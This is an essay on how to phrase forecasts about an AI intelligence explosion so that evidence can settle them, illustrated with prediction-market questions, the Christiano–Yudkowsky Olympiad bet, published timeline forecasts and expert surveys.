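# How to write a forecast about an intelligence explosion that evidence can settle

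## What an intelligence explosion is and what a forecast of one must specify

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration in AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research. Better systems help build still better ones, and if each round brings enough improvement, advances that would have taken years arrive within months. The idea dates from the 1960s and for decades was mainly a topic in philosophy. Now that AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them, many people forecast an explosion, and some give a date. Few say what observation would prove them right or wrong once that date has passed.

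The argument began with the British statistician I. J. Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good thought it "more probable than not" that the machine would exist before the twentieth century ended, in a passage that Vinge reprinted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). That forecast could be scored without a more precise definition, because no machine in 2000 came close to meeting Good's description. A loose definition becomes a problem when machines come close enough to meeting it that people disagree about whether they do.

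Good's "unquestionably" was too strong, because even if a machine can design a better machine, each improvement may be harder to make than the last. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if the loop is held up by a need for something AI cannot supply, such as computing power, data or human judgement. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers named the missing premise the proportionality thesis: more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. His definition is one of many collected in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026). Whether an explosion happens therefore depends on how much further improvement each improvement makes possible, and how quickly.

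### The current definition

The fullest recent statement is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026). Its 22 authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as "a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress" that compresses advances that would otherwise take years "into months or less".

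The acceleration could come from software, hardware or both. Software here means data, algorithms, code and the way a laboratory organises its research, and hardware means the quantity and quality of chips. A company can put an improved AI system to work on the next one almost at once, but it usually has to wait years for the factories that better chips need. Chan and colleagues therefore concentrate on a software-driven explosion, in which software advances alone are enough. A forecaster has to say whether only this version counts, because an AI-assisted boom in chip-making would meet the general definition but not the narrower one.

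This definition is good enough for an argument about policy but not for a bet. Chan and colleagues urge governments to gather data for detecting the onset of an explosion, but they acknowledge in a note that operationalising this event precisely is "tricky and remains an area for future work". To operationalise a question is to make it specific enough to check against events. Parallel's *The AI Forecasting Dictionary* (2019) was an early attempt to make this easier by giving question-writers shared definitions of AI terms.

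### Four events that people confuse

Part of the trouble is that "intelligence explosion" refers to several different events. The related term "recursive self-improvement" is also used inconsistently. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, observed in a note on the economists' paper that some writers apply the term to any feedback from AI into AI development, some only to feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth, and others only to fully autonomous development.

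AI can automate AI research without causing an intelligence explosion. According to company figures that Chan and colleagues cite, the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI did with no more than broad direction from people rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Even complete automation has no single obvious date. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, whose milestones appear in Cunningham's collection, distinguishes three points that might be years apart: when AI could first just barely keep a field going without humans, when removing the AI would slow the field more than removing the humans, and when the field would go faster if the humans left.

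Progress can also accelerate while humans still do the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's capability index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code was still in the low single digits of percent in January 2025, so AI-run research is a poor explanation for a speedup that began nine months earlier.

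Self-sustaining acceleration is a stronger condition than acceleration alone. Cunningham and colleagues use the term for when AI systems are enough to speed up progress in AI capabilities without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute (the computation used to train a model). By their rough calibration, this would require each additional point on Epoch's index to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, and see signs that it is rising. Chan and colleagues treat self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for a software-driven explosion. It is not sufficient, because the acceleration could be slight or end after a few months. It is also hard to forecast, because no leading company will hold its staff and chips constant to test for it.

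Superintelligence, finally, is a level of ability, however quickly AI reaches it. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, defines it as AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. AI could reach that level through steady progress, without an intelligence explosion, and an explosion could also stall before getting that far. AI may also become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it does so generally, in which case people would disagree about whether a forecast of "superintelligence" had come true.

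A forecaster should also explicitly rule out a meaning used in the economics literature. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, which is a property of an equation. Chan and colleagues note that real constraints make the infinite limit impossible, so a forecast of an explosion in this sense would be wrong whatever date it gave.

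### A question that perfect foresight could answer

Decision analysts test whether a question is clear by imagining a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the past, present and future but exercises no judgement. The question passes if the clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it meant. The guidance page *'Operationalizable' questions* quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's version of the test, which gives "Will the US decline as a world power?" as an example that fails. The clairvoyant could not answer that question until people agreed on what "decline" means.

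Questions about much more ordinary events can also be hard to settle. In 2016 Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would be regularly selling a dish made mainly of cultured meat (meat grown from animal cells) for less than $100. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* (Gil, 2021) describes one candidate, a company's test kitchen that at first served its cultured meat for free. It was unclear whether the kitchen was a restaurant, whether it was selling anything, and how often counted as "regularly". The bettors had to bring in an arbiter, who remained unsure of the verdict even after giving it.

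A version that passes the test might read, "By 31 December 2021, at least one business open to the public will have sold a dish that is more than half cultured animal cells by weight, at a menu price under $100, on thirty or more days within a single three-month period." The thirty-day threshold is arbitrary, but both sides would have accepted it in 2016, when neither knew which side it would favour.

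Such written rules are called the question's resolution criteria, and the person, panel or data source that applies them is called the resolver. If the criteria cannot be applied, the resolver can annul the question, which closes it without a yes or no.

### What the forecast has to settle

Two honest, well-informed readers could disagree in January 2031 about whether the forecast "there will be an intelligence explosion by 2030" came true. One might read "by 2030" as excluding the year 2030 and the other as including it, or one might ask whether the explosion had begun and the other whether it had finished. A forecaster can prevent both disagreements by giving a full date and saying whether the explosion must have begun or finished by then. The forecast must also specify four things that are harder to choose: what to measure, how large a speed-up counts and over what period, what must have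 caused the change, and who will judge the outcome and on what evidence.

A forecast of an intelligence explosion must specify what it measures, because the term can refer to rapid progress in AI systems or to the wider consequences of that progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) focuses mainly on the wider consequences, a century of technological progress in a few years. If by 2031 AI has advanced dramatically while medicine and industry have barely changed, a reader who looks at AI systems will say the explosion has happened, and a reader who looks at the wider consequences will say it hasn't.

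Readers who agree to look only at AI must still choose a measure. One candidate is a capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single score so that models from different years can be compared. The main public one is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Another candidate is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms and data. If a company trains on ten times as much compute as before, with methods that need a third as much for the same result, its effective compute has grown thirtyfold. The efficiency gains can be large. By one simple measure that Cunningham and colleagues give, the training needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

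These measures can diverge. If the cost of running AI fell a hundredfold in 2029 but no system could do anything new, only a measure that counts cost would show rapid progress. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how a measure of progress should weigh doing old tasks more cheaply against doing new ones. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and argues that AI capability has no true unit like the degree Celsius, so "twice as fast" describes the test as much as the thing tested. I think a forecaster can accept this objection if the question names one index and is only about that index, which makes the choice of index part of the forecast.

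A forecast must also specify a threshold for the acceleration factor, which is the rate of progress in the window (the period being examined) divided by the rate in the base period (the past period used for comparison). "Years into months" fixes neither the factor nor the two periods. It could describe two years of progress in eleven months, a factor of about 2.2, or three years in one month, a factor of 36. The choice of base period matters because progress sped up in 2024, according to Epoch. Four times the pace of the two years before that speed-up is only about twice the pace of the years after it.

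The choice of window can matter still more. Anthropic keeps an internal version of Epoch's index, known as AECI, and in 2026 it published trends on both sides of a possible break. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* analyzes those figures with the break in two different places. If the break is at the release of Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it is at the release of the next model, Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. The base rate is nearly the same in both cases. Readers who chose different breaks would therefore disagree about whether growth had tripled, even if they agreed on the data and on three as the threshold.

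The definition requires an acceleration driven by AI, but laboratories also speed up progress by buying chips and hiring people. If progress in 2029 is four times as fast as before and companies have meanwhile tripled their computing power, readers could disagree about whether the speedup came from AI systems doing research or from the added computing power. Attribution means judging how much of an acceleration came from AI and how much from those other inputs. A forecast has to state either the share that AI must account for or a test that stands in for that share.

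Uplift measures how much faster people work with AI than without it, so it is not a direct measure of research progress. Research also needs compute for experiments, and a laboratory whose staff work four times as fast does not advance four times as fast. Estimates of the gap differ. In a note for METR (2026), a researcher guesses that the overall rate of research progress would double once uplift reached about 3.5. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the figure at around five, while an estimate by Anthropic implies roughly forty. If a company announced an eightfold uplift in 2030, its rate of progress would therefore have more than doubled by the first two estimates but fallen far short of doubling by the third.

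Last, the forecaster must choose what evidence will count and who will judge it. Public benchmarks measure what AI systems can do, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that they cannot show how much those systems speed up AI development. Outsiders need records from inside the companies for that. One reader will accept a company's own account of its progress, but another will object that the company has a product to sell or a regulator to calm, and will wait for an independent audit that may never happen.

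Naming a source in advance helps only if the source provides the needed information. Gil recalls a market on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. The rules named the US Department of Defense as the source of confirmation. The missile flew, the department declined to comment, and the market resolved to no. Missing data can also cause a question to be annulled, which leaves it with no answer. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, put the historical annulment rate on the forecasting platform Metaculus at about 8%. When an expert checked 100 questions generated by their own system, three needed annulment, all because the necessary data were unavailable. Those questions ran for about three months at most, whereas a question about 2030 stays open for years, during which companies may stop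 publishing a figure it relies on or retire the benchmark behind that figure.

Even with tighter rules, a question's wording can settle the answer in a way that misses what the asker cared about. Gil calls such a question misaligned, and distinguishes it from an ambiguous one, whose wording does not settle the answer. The missile market was misaligned. Strict wording protects forecasters from an unpredictable judge when the drafters can foresee the cases that might arise. When they cannot, Gil sees some value in letting a trusted arbiter follow the spirit of the question, though forecasters must then predict the arbiter's decision as well as the event.

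## Forecasting questions and bets written so far

Forecasters have tried for years to turn the intelligence explosion into questions that a judge could answer. Many are on Metaculus or on Manifold, a site where anyone can write a question and others bet play money on the outcome. The questions about the explosion itself are still open, some with deadlines as late as 2040. Those that have closed concern narrower events. The best known is a wager on a mathematics competition, which had a clear winner but did little to resolve the disagreement that led to it.

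### Questions about the explosion itself

Manifold's *Will there be an intelligence explosion before 2035?* resolves to YES if there is "strong evidence" that an explosion "has taken place, or is taking place" before 1 January 2035. The date is exact, and the explosion only has to have begun by then. The judge must interpret almost everything else. AI must reach artificial general intelligence, roughly the ability to do most intellectual work as well as people do, but the question includes no test for this. AI must also enter a "rapid" cycle of self-improvement that leads it to "vastly" exceed human abilities in most cognitive domains, with "profound" effects on society. A drafter could make "most cognitive domains" countable by listing the domains, but the judge would still have to interpret "vastly".

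The examples of acceptable evidence add to the uncertainty. One is clear reports of language models that continuously train on data they generate, even with limited human assistance. Developers already train models partly on text that other models wrote, so a generous judge could treat this example as met today. The standard of proof also changes, from "strong evidence" to "consensus or compelling evidence" to "credible signs" that progress is sustained and accelerating. Because the question gives no minimum duration, a judge could not tell whether a cycle that began in October 2034 had been sustained. The question resolves NO by default.

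Its price on Manifold was 59% on 9 January 2025, with 12 traders, and 78% on 30 October, with 15. Because so few people were betting, and only with play money, the rise could reflect news about AI, a purchase by one optimist, or a change in how traders expected the question's creator to interpret "strong".

Manifold's *Software Intelligence Explosion by 2040?* mostly uses numbers instead of adjectives. For a YES, better software must make AI at least 100 times more capable for a given hardware cost within some five-year window, and AI must supply roughly 50–80% of the "brainpower" in research at leading laboratories by the later part of that window. If it is unclear whether AI-run research or added computing power drove the progress, the question resolves NO. In February 2026 the market had seven traders and a price of 66%.

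The hundredfold threshold requires only a 2.5-fold improvement each year for five years. The training needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since 2019, a pace equal to about 108-fold every five years. This pace might therefore satisfy the first clause without an explosion, leaving only the second to distinguish an explosion from ordinary progress. But the second clause gives a range, "50–80%", instead of a threshold, and there is no agreed way to measure a share of brainpower. A five-year window also fits poorly with a definition based on years of progress happening in months.

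Exact dates can also contradict each other. Manifold's *Hardware Intelligence Explosion by 2040?* requires a five-year window that ends before 1 January 2040, but its example of a valid window ends on that day.

Manifold's *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?* comes closer to "years into months". It requires both a superintelligence and disruptive change within six months of the first AGI. The starting point is a problem because an AI counts as AGI once there is a "general consensus among experts" that it does. Experts might agree only in 2029 that a system from 2027 had qualified, after the six months had already ended. This may be why, in February 2026, the options "before 2025" and "before 2026" still had prices slightly above 1%, although both dates had passed.

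### Months from weak AGI to superintelligence

*After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, a Metaculus question written by casens, asks how long it will take to get from a modest form of AGI to the first superintelligent AI. In November 2024 the median of 283 forecasters was 42 months, and the middle half of the distribution ran from 12 months to almost 12 years. The forecasters gave about a 2% chance to a gap of less than a day and nearly 11% to one of more than fifty years. By October 2026 the median had fallen to 28 months, with 357 forecasters. The question is still open, as are the two Metaculus questions on when weak and full AGI will arrive.

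The answer depends heavily on the starting date. Metaculus defines a weakly general AI as a single unified system that can pass four tests: a Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Prize, Winograd schemas (sentences with ambiguous pronouns), the mathematics section of the SAT, and the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. In February 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick counted all but the game as passed. He credited the three passes to three different models, but the definition requires one system to pass all four tests.

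Critics have long objected that a developer could train one network on exactly these tasks. That network would count as a unified system but might be bad at everything else and unable to improve AI. Forecasters who go by the title are then predicting a different event from those who go by the criteria, and the median blends their answers. One trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bought NO because of the Atari game and the unified-system clause. The stricter Metaculus question on full AGI has attracted similar doubts. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, seven traders gave a 76% chance that the system that meets that question's criteria will not be general enough for the market's creator to call it AGI.

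Between August 2025 and October 2026, the Metaculus estimate for full AGI moved from August 2033 to November 2030, while the estimate for weak AGI moved by only eleven weeks, from November to September 2027. The weak AGI estimate probably moved so little because it had come to depend on when somebody would bother to run an Atari test. The 28 months may therefore be a misleading forecast of how fast an explosion would go. If the last test is passed years after AI has become general in every useful sense, the measured interval will be short even if the real transition was slow.

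Metaculus has resolved a related question, whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of its release, and the answer was no. Anyone could check this because the question was only about what OpenAI would say.

### The Olympiad wager

The most instructive bet began as an argument about takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected a gradual takeoff with visible intermediate stages, but gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued for a sudden takeoff since at least 2008, debated him in late 2021. They agreed to look for predictions about the next five years that would favour one view over the other, but found almost none. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that this was because both expected steady progress over those years,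 and Yudkowsky expected it to last until shortly before the end of the world.

Yudkowsky suggested several events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year and a $10 trillion training run. Christiano did not expect these events before the critical period either. He was willing to bet on fast economic growth, but saw that Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet until just before the world ended.

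Christiano and Yudkowsky did disagree about AI progress in mathematics. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours, and a gold medal usually requires about five full solutions. Christiano (2022) recorded the terms of their bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold at least once from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. They staked reputation, which Christiano measured in bits. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16/8), or one bit, for having given the event twice the probability. Otherwise, Christiano would gain log₂(92/84), about an eighth of a bit.

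Christiano also wrote in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. This implies that he thought gold was a little over twice as likely if a hard takeoff was coming as if it wasn't. But he called the bet mostly "a brute test of a particular intuition" about a field he had never worked in. Theorem-proving had attracted little investment and had almost no trend to extrapolate, so the result would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded, well-funded areas, which was what the two disagreed about.

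The two had also worded the event differently, Yudkowsky as the "technical capability existing by end of 2025" and Christiano as an AI built before the contest. An AI finished in October 2025 that could solve that July's problems would satisfy Yudkowsky's wording but not Christiano's. Early in 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* argued over whether OpenAI's o3-mini could settle the bet by sitting the 2024 exam. Some held that success by a model that had never seen the problems would prove the capability existed. Others objected that a model built after an exam might have trained on its answers, which the words "built before the IMO" were meant to prevent. Christiano ruled that only the 2025 contest now counted.

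In July 2025 Christiano published a much longer set of rules on the Manifold page. "Built" meant that the software was written, the computers physically existed, and someone had already chosen the settings for the attempt. A company could not enter a hundred systems and report the best. Christiano would assume that a system had broken the time limit if it seemed to benefit from very large amounts of computing and the company would not say how long it had run. He would have put the probability at 10% if the bet had allowed attempts on the 2025 problems until December. Christiano wrote that if Yudkowsky claimed victory on such an attempt, "we just weren't predicting the same event". The market would probably still have resolved to YES, since its rules required only one of them to acknowledge success.

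On 19 July 2025, a week after the market's price had stood at 45%, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Two days later, Google announced the same score, which the Olympiad's own graders had certified. Christiano confirmed the result and the market resolved to YES.

Slightly different bets on the same exam would have had the opposite result. Christiano separately gave a 4% chance to AI solving the hardest problem, which did not happen, because neither system solved the sixth problem. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* resolved to NO because it required a model that outsiders could run. Yudkowsky had anticipated this kind of problem in 2021, when he dismissed a similar requirement that the winning AI be open-source as a "foolish little real-world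 obstacle".

Yudkowsky won the bet, but the result is hard to interpret as evidence about takeoff, because people on either side could cite the history as support. Christiano had thought that if AI won gold, it would probably be with a traditional theorem prover on an easy exam, so the win by general-purpose language models was a real surprise about mathematics. But a Google system had reached silver with 28 points the year before, which is the kind of intermediate step that people who expect a gradual takeoff would predict. In 2022, Astral Codex Ten advised readers to "update a little towards Eliezer, I guess" if AI won, and that still seems about right.

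### Milestones and haggling

Another approach is to divide a scenario into parts that resolve sooner. With input from the *AI 2027* team, Metaculus opened a series of questions on the scenario's milestones in AI capabilities, the race between the United States and China, and government oversight. The series had 16 questions by July 2026. Forecasters can use them to check whether the world is following the scenario well before the intelligence explosion is due. However, a correct prediction about government oversight or the race with China does not show that AI is speeding up AI research, so the scenario could be right about those and wrong about the explosion.

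Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* lets traders bet on individual predictions from the AI 2027 scenario. Its creator promised to avoid questions that are "impossible to resolve accurately". In March 2026 traders gave a 70% chance to the scenario's figure of $45 billion in annual revenue for the leading AI company, and 9% to China nationalising its AI research. Not all the numerical predictions were easy to check. An option on whether a public model would be trained with 10²⁷ operations by the end of 2025 was still at 28% more than two months after that deadline, probably because companies seldom publish such figures.

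Private bettors also have trouble with dates. One essayist put about 60% on economic growth like that in *AI 2027*, well over 10% a year. When readers pressed for a cash bet, the essayist offered one on US output growing by at least 10% in at least one of the next fifteen years. One reader objected that a rebound from a recession could produce such a year, and another that fifteen years was a strangely long horizon for someone who found *AI 2027* plausible. The essayist then put the chance of such growth by 2029 below 50%. The 60% estimate had no date, so this exchange clarified its meaning more than the original essay did.

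Even well-worded bets on distant events tie up the bettor's money. Soon after the Olympiad market opened, one trader pushed its price from 58% down to 40% and called the trade a steal, but complained that it would lock up funds for years. Prices on questions that run to 2035 or 2040 may be less reliable for this reason, since people who think a price is wrong have little reason to correct it.

### Two forecasts from November 2026

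In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, all expect that a Superhuman AI Researcher will "likely" arrive in 2027. They define its arrival as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. This forecast is narrower than the post's subtitle, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

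No company will ever face that choice, so no one will observe the preference. The group had the same problem with an earlier milestone, the point at which a company would rather fire its software engineers than give up AI coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that it was unclear what length of task an AI would have to complete to qualify, or whether any finite length would be enough. To make the new forecast resolvable, the authors would have to name the companies that count, choose an observable stand-in for the preference, such as a stated share of research done without human direction, and replace "likely" with a number. They give a 35–65% chance that their other milestone, AI able to automate all white-collar work, will be reached before 2028, but a resolver could score that forecast only if each author's own figure were listed by name.

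The condition that there be "no substantial deliberate slowdown" is the hardest part to repair. The same post urges companies to pause or slow down, so the condition might well fail. If one laboratory held back a model for three months in 2027 and no Superhuman AI Researcher appeared, the forecasters could call the forecast void and a critic could call it wrong. The forecast needs a definition of a slowdown, in months or in computing power, and a rule for whether a slowdown voids it.

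One of the group's forecasts has nearly been tested. In August 2026, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November. In November they calculated a figure of 1.7 from METR's assessment of Anthropic, and accepted that their model had been wrong. The forecast specified a quantity, a threshold and a date, but the measurement was too imprecise to settle it. METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 plausible for the overall speed-up, even before separating out AI's share.

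Three days later the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a forecast with a longer horizon, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). He expects AI to match the best human researchers at AI research within a couple of years, "and possibly only a couple of months". He expects that automating this research would then compress so much progress into one year that by 2030 AI would at least match the best human experts in every field.

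Patel's forecast predicts both an outcome and its cause. If AI matched the experts in 2029 after three years of steady improvement, the outcome would have occurred without the predicted compression of progress, and it is unclear from the text whether Patel would then have been right. A resolvable version would split the forecast into two questions. The first would need a list of fields and a way to compare AI with the best people in each, because falling short in just one, such as surgery or diplomacy, could make "every" false. The second would need a measure of progress, a base period, and an amount that counts as "so much". Both would need an exact date in place of "by 2030" and a probability, which Patel does not give.

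Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, responded that a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 was somewhat less than 50% likely. Informed people are therefore on opposite sides of even odds about an event one year away. This is about as good an opportunity for a bet as the subject offers, except that the two sides have no shared test for whether the event has happened.

### Faults that recur

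A proxy can be met without the change it is meant to indicate. Manifold's fast take-off market counts a change as disruptive if it includes one or two items from a list, such as solving a long-standing problem in mathematics. Patel points out that AI has now solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that carry a million-dollar award. If experts decided that the system responsible was an AGI, it would have met the market's test for disruption while changing little outside mathematics.

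An undefined adjective or adverb usually means the drafter has put off a decision. Mowshowitz acknowledges that self-improvement has no single starting moment, but finds it useful to speak of the point where it has "clearly begun in earnest", with humans increasingly out of the loop and further acceleration expected for what would once have been many years of progress. This is reasonable in discussion, but it would be circular as a resolution criterion, because the judge would have to forecast further acceleration to settle the question.

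Many forecasts also lack a default outcome for when evidence is thin. Manifold's *5-Year Superexponential Intelligence Explosion by 2040?* has one, resolving to NO if the evidence falls short of its description. With this default, the price reflects traders' estimate of the chance that an explosion both happens and leaves good evidence. Without a default, the outcome can depend on who resolves the question. The creator of Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* deleted their account, and a moderator who had bet heavily on NO had to help choose between two definitions of AGI. The moderator disclosed the bet and leaned towards the definition that seemed easier to satisfy, so that nobody could allege bias.

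## Expert surveys and judging panels

Some of the questions described above depend on expert opinion. The Manifold market, for example, requires a "general consensus among experts" that AGI exists. A forecaster can ask experts beforehand how likely an explosion is, or ask them afterwards whether one happened. Either way, their answers depend heavily on how the question defines an explosion.

### How surveys have defined an explosion

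AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has asked AI researchers nearly identical questions since 2016. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The survey's 2,778 respondents had all recently published at one of six leading venues. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

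AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gave some respondents a short argument and asked how likely it was to be "broadly correct". According to the argument, if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up progress in technology, including AI itself. This feedback loop could within five years make technology advance more than ten times faster.

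Of the 299 people who answered, 9% chose "quite likely" (81–100%), 20% "likely" (61–80%), 24% "about even chance" (41–60%), 24% "unlikely" (21–40%) and 23% "quite unlikely" (0–20%). The median falls in the 41–60% band. A journalist could truthfully report either that 53% of researchers gave the argument about an even chance or better, or that 71% did not think it likely.

Neither figure is the probability of an intelligence explosion. The argument is only that the loop "could" have this effect, so someone who thinks an explosion has a one-in-ten chance might still call the argument broadly correct. Its premise is that AI does nearly all research, with no date by which this will be true, and it is about technology as a whole, not AI alone.

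AI Impacts asked other randomly chosen respondents two questions that were more concrete. Both asked what would happen after "high-level machine intelligence" is reached, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological improvement would speed up dramatically, for instance tenfold, within two years of that point, and an 80% chance within thirty years. For the existence of machines "vastly better than humans at all professions", the median was 10% within two years and 60% within thirty.

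The two-year medians were the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so researchers' views of what would follow high-level machine intelligence hardly changed. But between the last two surveys, which came before and after the launch of ChatGPT, the date by which they gave it an even chance of arriving moved from 2060 to 2047.

That date also depends on the phrasing. When AI Impacts asked about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the even-odds date was 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. Respondents asked for the year in which the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 50% put it 17 years away on average, while the answers of those asked for probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years. Grace and colleagues do not know which framing is more accurate, so they average the results. If a forecast predicts an explosion "within two years of human-level AI", the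 start of those two years is just as uncertain.

### A question with numbers in it

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, wrote a much more precise question for a pilot study. They asked for the probability that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much within some two-year period as it had from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The two-year window is a third of the six-year base period, so the acceleration factor is three.

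The deadline is stricter than it looks, because the whole window must end before 2029 and so must open by the start of 2027. Suppose progress continues at the base pace through 2027 and then quadruples on 1 January 2028. The last eligible window would contain one year's worth of progress from 2027 and four years' worth from 2028. The total would be five years' worth, but six are required, so the answer would be no even though progress was four times as fast throughout 2028.

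The study surveyed eight experts on forecasting AI and ten superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments or on a public forecasting site. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. METR warns that some of the study's aggregates are fragile. With only eight experts, the median can move when one of them changes their mind.

If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the median forecasts would be 20.5% and 18%, which would remove most of the disagreement. Better-than-human scores on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, would change the forecasts little, because many participants already expected such scores by 2027.

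The groups remained far apart on what an acceleration would do to the world. The experts' median probabilities were above 18% for each of four extreme events, such as global energy use doubling in a year, while the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. A gap remained when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on this, so participants imagined different events even though the acceleration was defined numerically.

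The question also does not require AI to have caused the acceleration. If companies tripled the growth of their spending on chips, that could count too, though both groups thought a sharp acceleration in physical compute was unlikely. To decide when two models with different designs perform equally well, METR imagined a panel of experts who would compare the models' economic value. Nobody has convened this panel, so forecasters may not learn the answer even in 2029.

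### What researchers would accept as a sign

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The 14 core questions covered how AI might speed up AI research, whether the participants expected an intelligence explosion, which milestones would indicate one, and what governments and companies should do.

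The paper gives two definitions of an explosion. In its table of terms, an explosion is AI building ever better AI, faster each time, "resulting in exponential growth in AI capabilities", until the process no longer needs people. In the interview script, the result is "explosive growth in AI capabilities beyond our comprehension". Effective compute already grows roughly exponentially, so someone could think the exponential growth in the first definition had already happened while rejecting the second. Neither definition includes a growth factor or a date.

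Twenty of the 25 experts named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But 16 doubted that growth would be explosive, for technical reasons such as limits on computing power or data.

Twenty-two participants discussed milestones or evidence that would change their minds. Eight mentioned coding. One of them wanted 10,000 lines of code with no errors, and another wanted AI to complete tasks that take a person 40 hours. Five looked for what the paper calls existence proofs, such as an AI that trains a fairly small language model by itself, even unreliably. Others suggested a tenfold uplift for AI researchers, a new training method that an AI had invented and shown to work at scale, or the point when people could no longer understand how a model works.

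Almost all of these describe something AI can do or how much it helps, and none specifies how much faster AI itself would have to improve. They are therefore better as early signs than as resolution criteria, and an early sign can arrive without settling anything. For example, success in mathematics competitions was among the existence proofs, and AI had reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad weeks before the interviews began.

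One participant, a forecasting researcher, doubted that a precise threshold could capture what people fear, saying that the more concrete the threshold, "the more decoupled it becomes from the abstract intelligence explosion risk". Gil calls this problem misalignment. A drafter can reduce it but probably not remove it.

The sample was not random, and one author alone developed the categories for the analysis. Anthropic's model Claude then sorted the participants' positions for the charts. The study is therefore good evidence of the range of reasons researchers give, but weak evidence of how common each view is.

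### What a survey can settle

A survey can settle a forecast about what experts believe. For example, a clairvoyant could answer the question "In the first AI Impacts survey conducted after 1 January 2028, will the median answer on the explosion argument be above 60%?" The question would still need a rule for what happens if AI Impacts changes the wording or does not publish the results, which is a real possibility given the delay to the 2024 wave.

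The same limit applies to people with inside knowledge. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, reports that those companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research" and that nobody can easily predict how much this will accelerate progress. The statement could resolve a question about what the industry believed in July 2026, but not one about whether progress actually accelerated.

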